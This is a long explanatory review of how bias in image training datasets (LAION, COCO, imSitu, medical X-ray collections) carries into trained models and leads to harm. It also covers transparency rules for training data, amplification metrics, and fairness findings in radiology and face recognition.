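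Statisticians can use a dataset to estimate the chance that the next item will belong to a category not yet seen. The estimate is the share of items whose category appears exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If 12 of 1,000 photographs come from countries that appear only once in the set, the next photograph has about a 1.2% chance of coming from a new country. But this holds only for further pictures gathered in the same way. If the photographer worked only in English-speaking hospitals, the estimate doesn't apply to hospitals that use other languages.

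The list of labels can leave people out too. A door system trained only on doctors and nurses will classify a porter as one or the other. The choice of labels can also be a source of bias, even when every label is correct. Suppose the hospital opens the door for doctors and makes nurses ring a bell. With the staff in the invented set, a flawless classifier would make 340 of the 490 women (69%) and 60 of the 510 men (12%) ring the bell. An audit would report the association between gender and job, but removing every shortcut would not change those percentages. The fault, if it is one, is in using someone's job to decide who must ring. To check who needs to get through the door, the hospital would have to look at the ward's work rather than the photographs.

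### Collections that outsiders can't open

An outside auditor needs the images, and even public collections can lose them. LAION distributes links and captions, and the links stop working as websites change. It released LAION-400M in 2021, and by September 2022 Girrbach and colleagues could recover 375.7 million pairs, or 90.7%. They consider that enough for general conclusions. It is enough for large groups, but whether it is enough for a small group depends on which images disappeared. If a group appeared in 2% of the surviving images and 6% of the lost ones, its share of the original would have been about 2.4%, a fifth higher than in the audit. Teams that downloaded the collection at different times also have different copies, so a model may have trained on images that no later auditor can find.

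Leading developers of image generators mostly keep their training sets secret. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates descriptions of training data from access to it, and divides access into three kinds: asking whether a particular item is in the set, seeing part of the set, and seeing all of it. An auditor needs at least a random sample to find out how often the word "nurse" accompanies a picture of a woman. Yes-or-no answers about single pictures would hardly help, and a sample picked by the company might not be typical.

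The laws that Shen and colleagues examine mostly require descriptions of datasets. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources and whether the datasets contain personal information. Outsiders can't easily check such descriptions, because a model can memorise a picture without reproducing it, and nobody can confirm that a list of sources is complete without knowing which omissions to look for.

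Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, a rule separate from the Act's duties to examine data for bias. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), one aim is to help businesses that build on a model assess the diversity of its data to avoid discrimination. But companies don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources. They choose one of three very broad size ranges for each type of data, such as text or images. They must name large public datasets, but can describe many private ones in general terms. For scraped material, they list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. The Commission presents this as a balance with trade secrets. Shen and colleagues would call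 the result a specification gap, a mismatch between what a rule is for and what it makes companies disclose.

With a list of domains, an auditor could still sample pictures from those sites. However, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found in August 2026 that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also notes that most companies mention Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The archive grows over time, so it is unclear which pages they used.

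Publication of training data summaries has improved under pressure. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the template. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August and can seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information to companies on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that regulators asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules and contacted developers who hadn't published the summary.

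AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list, now has 80 summaries and 46 models for which the researchers think one is missing. They grade each summary from A+ to F on how clear and detailed it is (transparency) and on whether readers can act on it (usefulness). These are some of the grades for image generators:

| Model | Company | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBO | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
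| Firefly | Adobe | C+ | B+ |
| FLUX.3 | Black Forest Labs | B | C |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| GPT Images 2.0 | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Muse Image | Meta | C | D+ |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | C | D |
| Midjourney's models | Midjourney | D | D+ |

AIAL found no summary for Google's Imagen 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, or for the FLUX.2 models. The grades also don't measure what a bias auditor needs. A company could earn an A+ without counting the people in its pictures, because the template doesn't require it.

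When a company keeps its training set private, auditors can examine public collections as stand-ins. This is reasonable for models trained on LAION's data but a guess for others, because a company's filters and licensed pictures can change the mix of images a great deal. Auditors can also test the model itself, but that wouldn't show whether the training images caused the differences they found.

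Developers face neither problem. A company could count how often each caption word appears with each perceived group and publish the table without revealing any images, but outsiders would have to trust the counts. Shen and colleagues see two options, requiring more disclosure or developing technical methods for checking a company's statements while exposing less of its data.

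## How far dataset bias carries into trained models

Even a developer who counts what is in a training set can't be sure from those counts how the trained model will behave. In bias transfer, a bias measured in a dataset also appears in a model trained on it. In bias amplification, the model shows that bias more strongly than the data did.

Suppose the hospital trains a classifier on the invented photographs of doctors and nurses, then tests it on 1,000 new ones with the same mix of people. The classifier labels the correct number of people as nurses, 400, but 372 of them (93%) are women, compared with 85% of the nurses in the training photographs. Relative to an even split, it has reproduced the training set's skew of 35 percentage points toward women and added another eight.

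Only the eight points count as amplification. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that amplification is measured against the training data, so nobody has to decide beforehand which shares would be fair. A classifier whose predicted nurses were exactly 85% women would have zero amplification, even though it had reproduced all of the skew in its training data.

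### Measuring amplification

The first widely used measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. For an output *o*, such as "nurse", and a group *g*, they calculate a bias score from the number of images c that have both:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where the sum covers all groups. They calculate the score once on the training labels (b*) and once on the model's predictions for new images (b̃). With |O| outputs and |G| groups, the mean amplification is

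(1/|O|) Σ [b̃(o, g) − b*(o, g)],

and the sum covers only pairs for which b* is greater than 1/|G|, meaning that the group has more than an even share. In the example, women's share of the nurses rises by 0.08. The classifier labels the other 600 people as doctors, and 482 of them are men, so men's share of the doctors rises from 75% to 80%. The mean amplification is 0.067.

Zhao and colleagues tested models that predicted a person's gender together with an object or an activity. In imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with who is doing what, men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images but 16% in the predictions. The average amplification, meaning the increase in the majority gender's share from training images to predictions, was 0.050 across all activities and 0.072 for activities in which one gender already had at least 70% of the images.

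### Separating the two directions

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) re-examined the published predictions for COCO and found that the score can get the sign of a bias wrong. Men appear in 71% of all the images but only 56% of the oven images, so ovens are linked with women. The rule about even shares treats ovens as linked with men because 56% is more than half. The model lowered men's share of the oven images by ten points, which strengthened the link with women, but the score counted the change as a reduction in bias.

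The score also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of mistake. A second classifier might get every job right but label 32 of the 60 male nurses as women, so women would again make up 93% of the nurses in its output. In the first classifier, gender affects the predicted job, and the hospital could fix this by weakening that link. In the second, the job affects the predicted gender, and the simplest fix is to stop predicting gender, which the door system doesn't need.

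Wang and Russakovsky's measure separates the two. For an attribute *a* (here, a gender) and a task label *t*, let y be 1 if the two appear together more often than chance would give, and 0 otherwise. Then

BiasAmp = (1 / (|A||T|)) Σ [y Δ − (1 − y) Δ],

where |A| and |T| are the numbers of attributes and labels, and Δ depends on the direction:

- attribute to task: Δ = P(predicted t | a) − P(t | a)
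- task to attribute: Δ = P(predicted a | t) − P(a | t)

The first classifier labels 75.9% of the women as nurses, compared with a true share of 69.4%, and 5.5% of the men, compared with a true share of 11.8%. Its attribute-to-task amplification is 0.064. The second classifier has zero attribute-to-task amplification, but its task-to-attribute Δ for women and nurses is 0.08.

On COCO, the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the two shares matched, and the original amplification score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own correction had only reduced it to 0.021. Most of the reported amplification on COCO therefore came from a cut-off that made the model choose "man" too often.

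Wang and Russakovsky still found some amplification when they measured the two directions separately. They trained their own network five times with matched cut-offs. Gender had almost no effect on which objects the network predicted (0.0009, with a margin of 0.0017), but the objects did affect its gender predictions (0.027, with a margin of 0.013). The second figure rose to 0.049 when they masked the people in the photographs, because the network could use only the surroundings.

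Error margins matter because two training runs can reach the same accuracy and still differ a lot in bias. When Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network on CelebA, bias varied too much between runs to tell which kind was fairest. Changing the ratio of common to rare combinations, such as young women to older women, had a clear effect despite this variation. The two researchers also checked 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave no error bars for a fairness measure.

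An amplification figure, like a representation skew, depends on the chosen baseline. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. Its task-to-attribute amplification was 0.137 measured against equal shares, but −0.125 when the same answers were measured against US labour statistics.

### Gender in LAION-400M and in trained models

The most direct test of transfer at web scale uses the gender labels that Girrbach and colleagues assigned to the people in LAION-400M. They took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and 356 words from a second list with more adjectives, all of which appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they collected the pictures that showed only men or only women and defined the dataset bias as the share that showed women.

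They measured the bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M by comparing each word's embedding with those of pictures of women and of men:

d = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / (standard deviation of all the similarities).

The researchers tested two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, both from 2022. For each word, they repeated a prompt such as "A picture of a sailor" until they had 100 images that each showed one recognisable man or woman, or had tried 500 times. They measured a model's bias for the word as the share of those images that showed a woman.

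Girrbach and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts a model's bias for each word from the dataset bias. They report the quality of the fit as R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(m − m̂)² / Σ(m − m̄)².

Here m is the model's bias for a word, m̂ is the line's prediction, and m̄ is the average of m over all words. With the larger list of words, R² was 0.64 and 0.63 for the two generators. For a CLIP model, it was 0.71 with test pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.64 and 0.57 with pictures from two other sources. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was worse for the second list, probably because many of its words often describe things other than people.

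An R² of 0.64 means that the line accounts for 64% of the variation between words, not that 64% of the model's bias came from the data. Suppose a generator showed women half as often as the training data did, so that they fell from 85% to 42.5% of nurses and from 25% to 12.5% of doctors. A straight line would fit perfectly, so R² would be 1, even though the generator had added a large skew towards men. R² therefore can't detect a uniform shift or amplification.

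The line also predicts single words imprecisely. Its typical error is √(1 − 0.64), or 60%, of the standard deviation between words. If the women's share varied between words by a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), the prediction for one word would typically be off by 15 points. That is accurate enough to rank occupations, but not to predict whether a generator will show 70% or 90% women for "nurse".

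Girrbach and colleagues did not train any model on altered data, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the captions caused the bias. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, yet the counts from LAION-400M still predicted their bias well. This helps auditors who have to use a public collection in place of a private one, but it also suggests that the counts partly measure patterns common across the whole web. The figures for the generators may also be inflated, because InternVL3-2B labelled the gender of everyone in the generated images and had helped to label the examples used to train the classifier for LAION-400M. If it tends to label people in uniform as men, it would have skewed both measurements in the same direction.

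The cause of the other third of the variation is less clear. Sampling noise in the generated images explains only a small part, since with 100 images per word, chance would add at most about 4% to the variation if the standard deviation were 25 points. Curved relationships also explain little, as fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points.

Girrbach and colleagues think indirect links are a more promising explanation. For example, "stethoscope" might rarely appear with a recognisable person but often share captions with "doctor", and so pick up that word's association with men. The training method and amplification by the model may also matter, but testing either would mean training CLIP models from scratch.

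Their results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the words with people who weren't White. The classifier labelled only about 7% of the people in the collection as Black. Among 100 usable pictures for a word, about seven would show people labelled Black, and three more would raise the share from 7% to 10%. The earlier audit's results for crime words were clearer partly because Girrbach and colleagues pooled all 63 words. The association between crime captions and Middle Eastern people may well transfer to models, but this experiment doesn't show whether it does.

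### Which training set, and how large a model

Two large comparisons tested whether the choice of training set matters more than the design of the model. Neither included a count of what was in the sets, so they can't show which audit findings carry over into trained models.

Ghate and colleagues linked more sophisticated filters with stronger associations. They ran 26 tests on each of their 131 CLIP models and used a regression to separate the influences on the scores. They compared every family of training sets with CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with the word "person". Models trained on the DFN sets, which use a network to pick out good image-caption pairs, had association scores 0.61 standard deviations higher, and those trained on the LAION family scored 0.33 higher. Neither the number of parameters nor the size of the training set had a detectable effect.

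Those coefficients measure more than prejudice. The 26 tests include ones for whether a model associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, and more with musical instruments than with weapons, and these produced the largest scores. Models that did better on ordinary image tasks also tended to have stronger harmless associations like these. Some of the DFN figure may therefore come from better learning in general.

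*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, published in July 2026, measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy for whichever group it handles worst. One test asked for hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are the difficult group. The other, UrbanCars, uses assembled pictures in which the background and a nearby object may both suggest the wrong type of car. The table gives rank correlations across the 194 models:

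| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When only the size of the network changed, the larger network did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, larger networks did worse about as often as they did better, and their worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average. Larger networks seem to get better at using the surroundings, which helps when the surroundings agree with the label but not when they conflict with it.

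Data quality seemed to matter as well as quantity. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered set, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%. These averages cover different kinds of network, so filtering can't account for the whole gap, but in a smaller comparison of matched networks, those trained on larger and better-filtered sets also scored higher.

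DFN did well in one study and badly in the other. Its largest set, DFN-5B, gave the best average worst-group accuracy on CelebA (86.2%), but the DFN family had the strongest associations in Ghate and colleagues' tests. Both results can hold, because a model can separate hair colour from gender well and still place one group's pictures closer to pleasant words. A builder who chooses a filtered set to avoid shortcuts can't assume that it will also weaken stereotypes.

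### Balanced labels, unbalanced models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tested whether removing gender associations from a dataset removes the bias in models trained on it. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, they discarded images from COCO and imSitu until each label appeared equally often with men and with women.

"Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough" (Wang et al., 2019) measures bias as leakage, which is how well a small network, called an attacker, can guess the gender of the person in an image from its labels alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study trained one attacker on the true labels and another on a model's predictions. A model makes mistakes, and random mistakes make gender harder to guess, so the study also added random errors to the true labels until they were only as accurate as the model. Amplification is the model's leakage minus the leakage from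 those altered labels.

| Training images | True labels | True labels with random errors | Model's predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

After balancing, the true labels were almost useless for guessing gender, but bias amplification stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to unlabelled features of the images. For example, a collection might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, often with children in the picture. If children appear more with women than with men in the rest of the collection, a model that associates children with cooking will label too many women as cooking.

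The amplification column probably overstates the problem. The attacker for the true labels received only whether each label was present, while the other attacker received the model's numerical score for every label. The scores contain more information, so they could reveal more about gender even if the model had no particular bias.

Comparing one model with another avoids this. Balancing hardly helped in imSitu, where it cut leakage from the true labels by 14 points but leakage from the predictions by only two. It helped somewhat in COCO, where leakage from the predictions fell by seven points. However, the COCO training set shrank from about 23,000 images to about 6,000, and the model's average precision fell from 58.2 to 48.2.

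Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, ran a similar test at a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI. They trained some on the original data and others on a version with equal numbers of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation, which meant dropping about 10% of the pairs. Because the researchers controlled the data, their results are better evidence of causation than the correlations in LAION-400M.

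Balancing the training data reduced two kinds of bias in the models. One was a general tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for pictures that gave no reason for either. The other was the gap between men and women in how strongly a model linked their pictures with each occupation. Longer training on the original data widened that gap.

A stricter version of the data also removed correlations between gender and related things that a language model had suggested, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the general tilt further but widened the occupation gap, probably because the method couldn't meet so many conditions at once. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing the data helps but isn't enough to make a model behave fairly in use.

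### What fine-tuning changes

Many builders start with a model that somebody else trained and fine-tune it, meaning they train it a little longer on a smaller dataset of their own. An audit of that dataset covers only part of the data the final model learned from. Salman and colleagues reported in 2022 that the original model's biases can persist after fine-tuning, while Wang and Russakovsky reported in 2023 that the new data can overwrite them.

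How far dataset bias carries into a trained model may depend on the kind of bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained some models in two stages, switching between original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of training. The models' general tilt towards one gender depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only a tenth of training. The links between gender and occupation changed in proportion to the total time on balanced data, whether it came first or last.

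A hospital that fine-tuned a general model on a small, balanced set of staff photographs could therefore expect to correct an overall preference for men fairly quickly, but it should expect more of the learned link between women and nursing to remain. The experiment covered only CLIP models and perceived gender, and its last stage used 100 million image-text pairs, far more than a hospital would have.

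Fine-tuning can also add bias. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) compared 103 image generators released between August 2022 and December 2024. Generators adapted to an artistic style were more biased than general-purpose ones, which became less biased over the period. Vice and colleagues measured how far the pictures departed from the objects in the prompt, for instance by adding a tree to a picture of an apple, so their results don't cover stereotypes about people.

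### Apparent amplification in image generators

Some amplification disappears when the auditor compares the right parts of the data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked at 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion and its LAION training data. For each occupation they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared the percentage of women in those images (G) with the percentage in training images whose captions named the occupation (T):

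amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those in the generated images, a drop of 15 points. But more than half of the training captions mention gender, and people mention it most when it's unexpected. In training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women mentioned gender, compared with 30% for men. The prompt "engineer" is more like a caption that doesn't mention gender. Among engineers in training images with such captions, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

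Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were more like their prompts. These are the averages for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Training captions used | Amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.7 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.8 |
| The most similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.4 |

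With the training captions as prompts, there was hardly any amplification left. The remaining 4.4 points also vary a lot with the prompt's wording, from 1.1 for "A photo of the face of" to 8.7 for "A portrait photo of". The averages exclude occupations that leaned towards one gender in training and the other in generation, so they don't cover the cases in which the training data would have predicted the wrong gender.

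An auditor who wants to predict what a generator will draw for "nurse" should count the women and men in pictures whose captions say "nurse" without a gender. Suppose 85% of the nurses in a collection are women, and captions often say "male nurse" but rarely "female nurse". Women might then make up 93% of the nurses in pictures with gender-free captions, and a generator that drew 93% women would be reproducing its training data accurately.

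A shortage of training pictures of a group can't explain every stereotype. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image generators with pairs of prompts such as "rich" and "poor". If a generator shows too many White people for both prompts, a shortage of other people in its training data is a plausible cause. If it shows too many for "rich" and too few for "poor", a shortage can't be the whole reason, because the share of White people changes with the meaning of the prompt.

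Their score starts at 50 and rises when the errors switch direction in this way. All eight generators scored between 62 and 66. PixArt, which was trained on much less data than the others, matched population figures worst overall but had a typical score. Luo and colleagues conclude that stereotypes come from the associations in the data, not from its size. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the generators' outputs and didn't measure any training set. The score also doesn't show how much of a generator's bias each cause explains.

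Some of the differences arose after the main training. Three of the eight models are faster versions of the generator SDXL, made by distillation, in which a quicker model learns to imitate a slower one. All three matched population figures less closely than SDXL did, scoring 85.8 to 87.8 against its 89.3. The gaps are small, but counting SDXL's training images would not have revealed them.

### How the test images affect the result

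To measure transfer, a researcher has to measure the model as well as the data, and the pictures used for the test can carry the same bias. Images from COCO are a common choice. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, searched COCO with captions from which they had removed any mention of gender, and checked the mix of men and women in the results. Their measure takes the group that gains the most:

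MaxSkew = ln(share of the search results / share of the whole collection).

If men are half of the collection and 17 of the top 25 results, MaxSkew is ln(0.68 / 0.50), or 0.31.

The control was a search program that can't have learned anything about gender, because it only compares the words of the query with the words of each image's captions, after gender has been removed in the same way. For gender imbalance in the top 25 results, it scored 0.29 and CLIP scored 0.28. Random results scored 0.15, because a sample of 25 is rarely an even split. The word-matching program does badly because COCO's pictures of skateboarders, for example, show mostly men, so any program that correctly finds skateboarders will return mostly men. Discarding men's images until the totals were equal hardly helped (0.25 against 0.24), because the imbalance within each activity remained.

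Smith and colleagues used an image editor to turn the person in each of 3,973 COCO photographs into a man in one copy and a woman in another, leaving the background unchanged. Five CLIP-style models had gender-bias scores between 0.23 and 0.29 on the original photographs and between 0.22 and 0.24 on the edited pairs. The researchers conclude that much of the gender bias measured in such models comes from correlations between gender and the surroundings.

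The figures support that claim more for the differences between models than for the level of their scores. CLIP's score fell only from 0.27 to 0.23, still well above what random results would probably give. Each pair has the same background, so whatever remains must come from the people in the pictures, including any stereotyped clothes or beards that the editor added.

A model can appear to have learned a dataset's bias because it was tested on images from the same dataset. Suppose an auditor finds that skateboards in COCO appear more often with men, trains a model on COCO and tests it on other COCO images. The model's skateboard predictions will also appear more often with men, even if it relies only on the skateboard. To attribute the link to the model, the auditor needs test images in which men and women skateboard equally often.

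### Which findings carry over

The ranking of common words by gender is the audit finding that carries over most predictably to trained models. If "nurse" is associated with women more than "doctor" is in captions that resemble the eventual prompts, a CLIP model or an image generator trained on those captions will very probably rank the two words the same way. The evidence is strongest for perceived gender, for words that appear in many captions, and for models trained mostly on web captions. Predictions of the size of the gender gap for a single word are much less reliable.

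If a dataset has too few images of a group, a model trained on it will probably reflect that shortage, but a short period of fine-tuning on different data can change this. A builder who plans to fine-tune should therefore audit the last dataset as carefully as the first. Associations between groups and labels are harder to remove by fine-tuning, so for those associations an audit of the original data stays relevant longer.

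The least dependable prediction is that a clean dataset will produce a clean model. When imSitu's gender counts were equal for every activity, a model trained on those images still revealed the person's gender three times out of four. There isn't yet enough evidence to predict in either direction for race or for words that appear in few captions.

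## Whether an audit finding predicts harm to people

A bias that a model picks up from its dataset harms people only if someone uses the model in a way that lets the bias affect them. The harm can come from a decision about a person or from how pictures portray a group.

### Harm through decisions and harm through portrayal

A model harms someone through a decision when its output changes how others treat that person. For example, a doctor might send a sick patient home, or the police might arrest the wrong man. A model can also harm people through portrayal, which doesn't require a decision. Suppose the hospital in the running example uses an image generator to make recruitment posters, and every nurse on them is a woman. Some men may conclude that nursing isn't for them, even though the hospital hasn't turned anyone away from a job.

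*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on image generators. Participants in several user studies described stereotyped pictures as disparaging. Two other cited studies found that pictures can change people's beliefs about how common a group is in the real world, although one dates from 2015, before today's generators existed. The review also criticises audits for measuring how far a generator is from some ideal without stating what distance would be acceptable. In one audit, only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. Whether the other 35 count as harmful depends on a threshold, which most such audits don't set.

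Audit findings probably predict harm through portrayal better than harm through decisions, because fewer things have to happen in between. A viewer only has to see the picture. Some content does harm before anyone trains a model at all, such as the voyeuristic photographs in ImageNet. For decisions, the argument from an audit finding to an injured person has four premises:

1. The skew in the dataset is real.
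2. The model absorbs it.
3. The skew appears in the task people use the model for.
4. Using the model for that task hurts someone.

The argument that an audit finding predicts harm has four premises: the skew is real, the model absorbs it, it affects the model's task, and that effect harms people. Labelling errors and small groups can create a skew that isn't real, and models absorb some skews much more reliably than others. A real skew that a model has absorbed may still have no effect on the task. If an auditor were 80% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold would be 0.8⁴, or 41%.

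The same photographs, model and error rate can lead to harm in one use and not in another. Suppose the classifier in the hospital's door system labels some women doctors as nurses. If the door opens for both jobs, the mistake does no harm, but if nurses have to ring a bell, a doctor running to an emergency loses time.

If one premise fails, the audit finding doesn't lead to harm by this route, but people can still get hurt by another.

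### Missed disease in chest X-rays

The best-studied decision harm in medical imaging is underdiagnosis, when a model labels a sick patient healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH set, and on a combination of all three with 707,626 images. For each group of patients, they calculated

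underdiagnosis rate = (sick patients labelled "no finding") / (all sick patients).

In MIMIC-CXR, the model's underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick people it labelled healthy, was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. The model labelled healthy people sick less often in the groups it underdiagnosed, so it was skewed towards "healthy" for these patients rather than making more errors of every kind.

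Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested research models, so they measured the models' errors, not harm to patients. Their concern is triage, where a model decides which X-rays a doctor reads first and a sick patient labelled healthy waits longer. The true gaps between patient groups could also be larger than the measured ones. Software extracted the reference labels from doctors' reports, so if a doctor and the model both missed a disease, the model's answer counted as correct.

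Which group is worse off also depends on how a clinic uses the output. In this invented example, a model reads X-rays from 100 younger and 100 older patients:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 20 | 60 |
| Sick patients labelled healthy | 6 | 9 |
| Healthy patients labelled healthy | 64 | 28 |
| Share of sick patients missed | 30% | 15% |
| Share of "healthy" labels that are wrong | 9% | 24% |

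The model is twice as likely to miss disease in a sick younger patient as in a sick older one, which matters most if it sets the order of the queue. But its "healthy" label is wrong almost three times as often for older patients, and that matters most if doctors skip the X-rays the model has cleared. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a similar reversal in their own results, where a "healthy" label was wrong more often for men than for women and more often for older patients than for younger ones.

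Newer models haven't removed these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a 2025 study of chest X-ray models, found that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

### Fairness at one hospital and the next

A model that treats groups equally where it was developed may not do so elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used six training methods to train 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays to recognise four conditions. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups in the rate of missed disease reached 30%. Training on more equal proportions of each group reduced the gaps only in some cases. Methods that corrected for demographic shortcuts could nearly close them with little loss of accuracy,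 as long as the test X-rays came from the same source as the training X-rays.

The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Accuracy carried over well, but fairness often didn't. For each of 16 combinations of condition and patient attribute, they measured how closely the models' fairness gaps on the original data correlated with their gaps on the new X-rays. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age, so the fairest models on the original data were also the fairest on the new X-rays. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax by sex and race, so models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the new X-rays. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and another three were positive but below 0.5.

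Yang and colleagues compared models, not datasets, so their results are indirect evidence about dataset audits. Still, if a direct measurement of a model's fairness fails to carry over in half the cases, a prediction based on the training images is unlikely to do better. The models whose embeddings contained the least information about patients' demographics often stayed fairest at new hospitals. An auditor can check a model's embeddings only once it has been trained, though this can be done before anyone uses it.

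A model's accuracy can depend as much on the equipment as on the patients. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that found 87% of cases when its makers validated it. In public clinics in northern India, it found 60% to 80% of cases and wrongly flagged up to 86% of people without the disease (a specificity of 14%), partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer pictures than those used in validation. Counting the patients in the training data by age, sex and ethnicity would not have revealed the difference in cameras.

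For most commercial products, nobody outside the company can tell whether such gaps exist. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 gave both the number of patients in each demographic group and the product's results for that group, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Recent studies were no more likely than older ones to report results by group.

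An overall score can hide a large gap. If a product finds a share S of all cases and a group makes up a share x of the sick patients, the lowest possible score for that group is

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x.

In studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a widely tested product, sensitivity averaged 84% and 47% of the patients were women. At that sensitivity, the product misses 16 of every 100 sick patients. If all 16 were women, it would find only 31 of the 47 sick women, or 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of a test set, so the product could miss all of the sick Asian patients. Walston and colleagues present these figures as mathematical limits and have no evidence that any product performs this badly. They assume that each group's share of the sick patients equals its share of all patients.

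Testing the groups separately would answer the question, but it takes many patients. At a site where 10% of patients have tuberculosis, a study would need about 1,400 people of each sex to measure sensitivity reliably for both. Fourteen of 21 tuberculosis datasets may have been too small for this.

Having a doctor check the model's output doesn't remove the risk. *Inequity in imaging* (Parkar, Offiah and colleagues, 2025), a statement from a committee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies of mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays in which wrong AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions.

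### Face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs that developers submit. In a search, the program compares one photograph with a database of known people, called a gallery. A false positive occurs when the program reports a match for someone who isn't in the gallery.

Some current programs still have very large gaps in false positive rates between demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) includes examples in which the rate is about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. In another example, the rate is at most three times the rate for Eastern European women.

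These figures reflect both the risk of error in each comparison and the makeup of the gallery, because a person is more likely to be falsely matched if the gallery contains more people like them. NIST's gallery had 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 Eastern European and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches are within a group, dividing each figure by the group's size relative to the Eastern European group gives a rough correction. The East Asian figure falls to about 60 times the Eastern European one (200 ÷ 3.4), and the West African figure rises to about 50 times (19 ÷ 0.38). The uncorrected figure is about ten times higher for East Asian women than for West African women, but the two groups seem to face a similar risk in any one comparison.

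In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST researcher Grother (2026) avoids the effect of gallery size by comparing photographs in pairs. For men aged 20 to 35, one program wrongly matched between 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 1,550 pairs, depending on where the men were born. The program used the same threshold for everyone, as most systems do.

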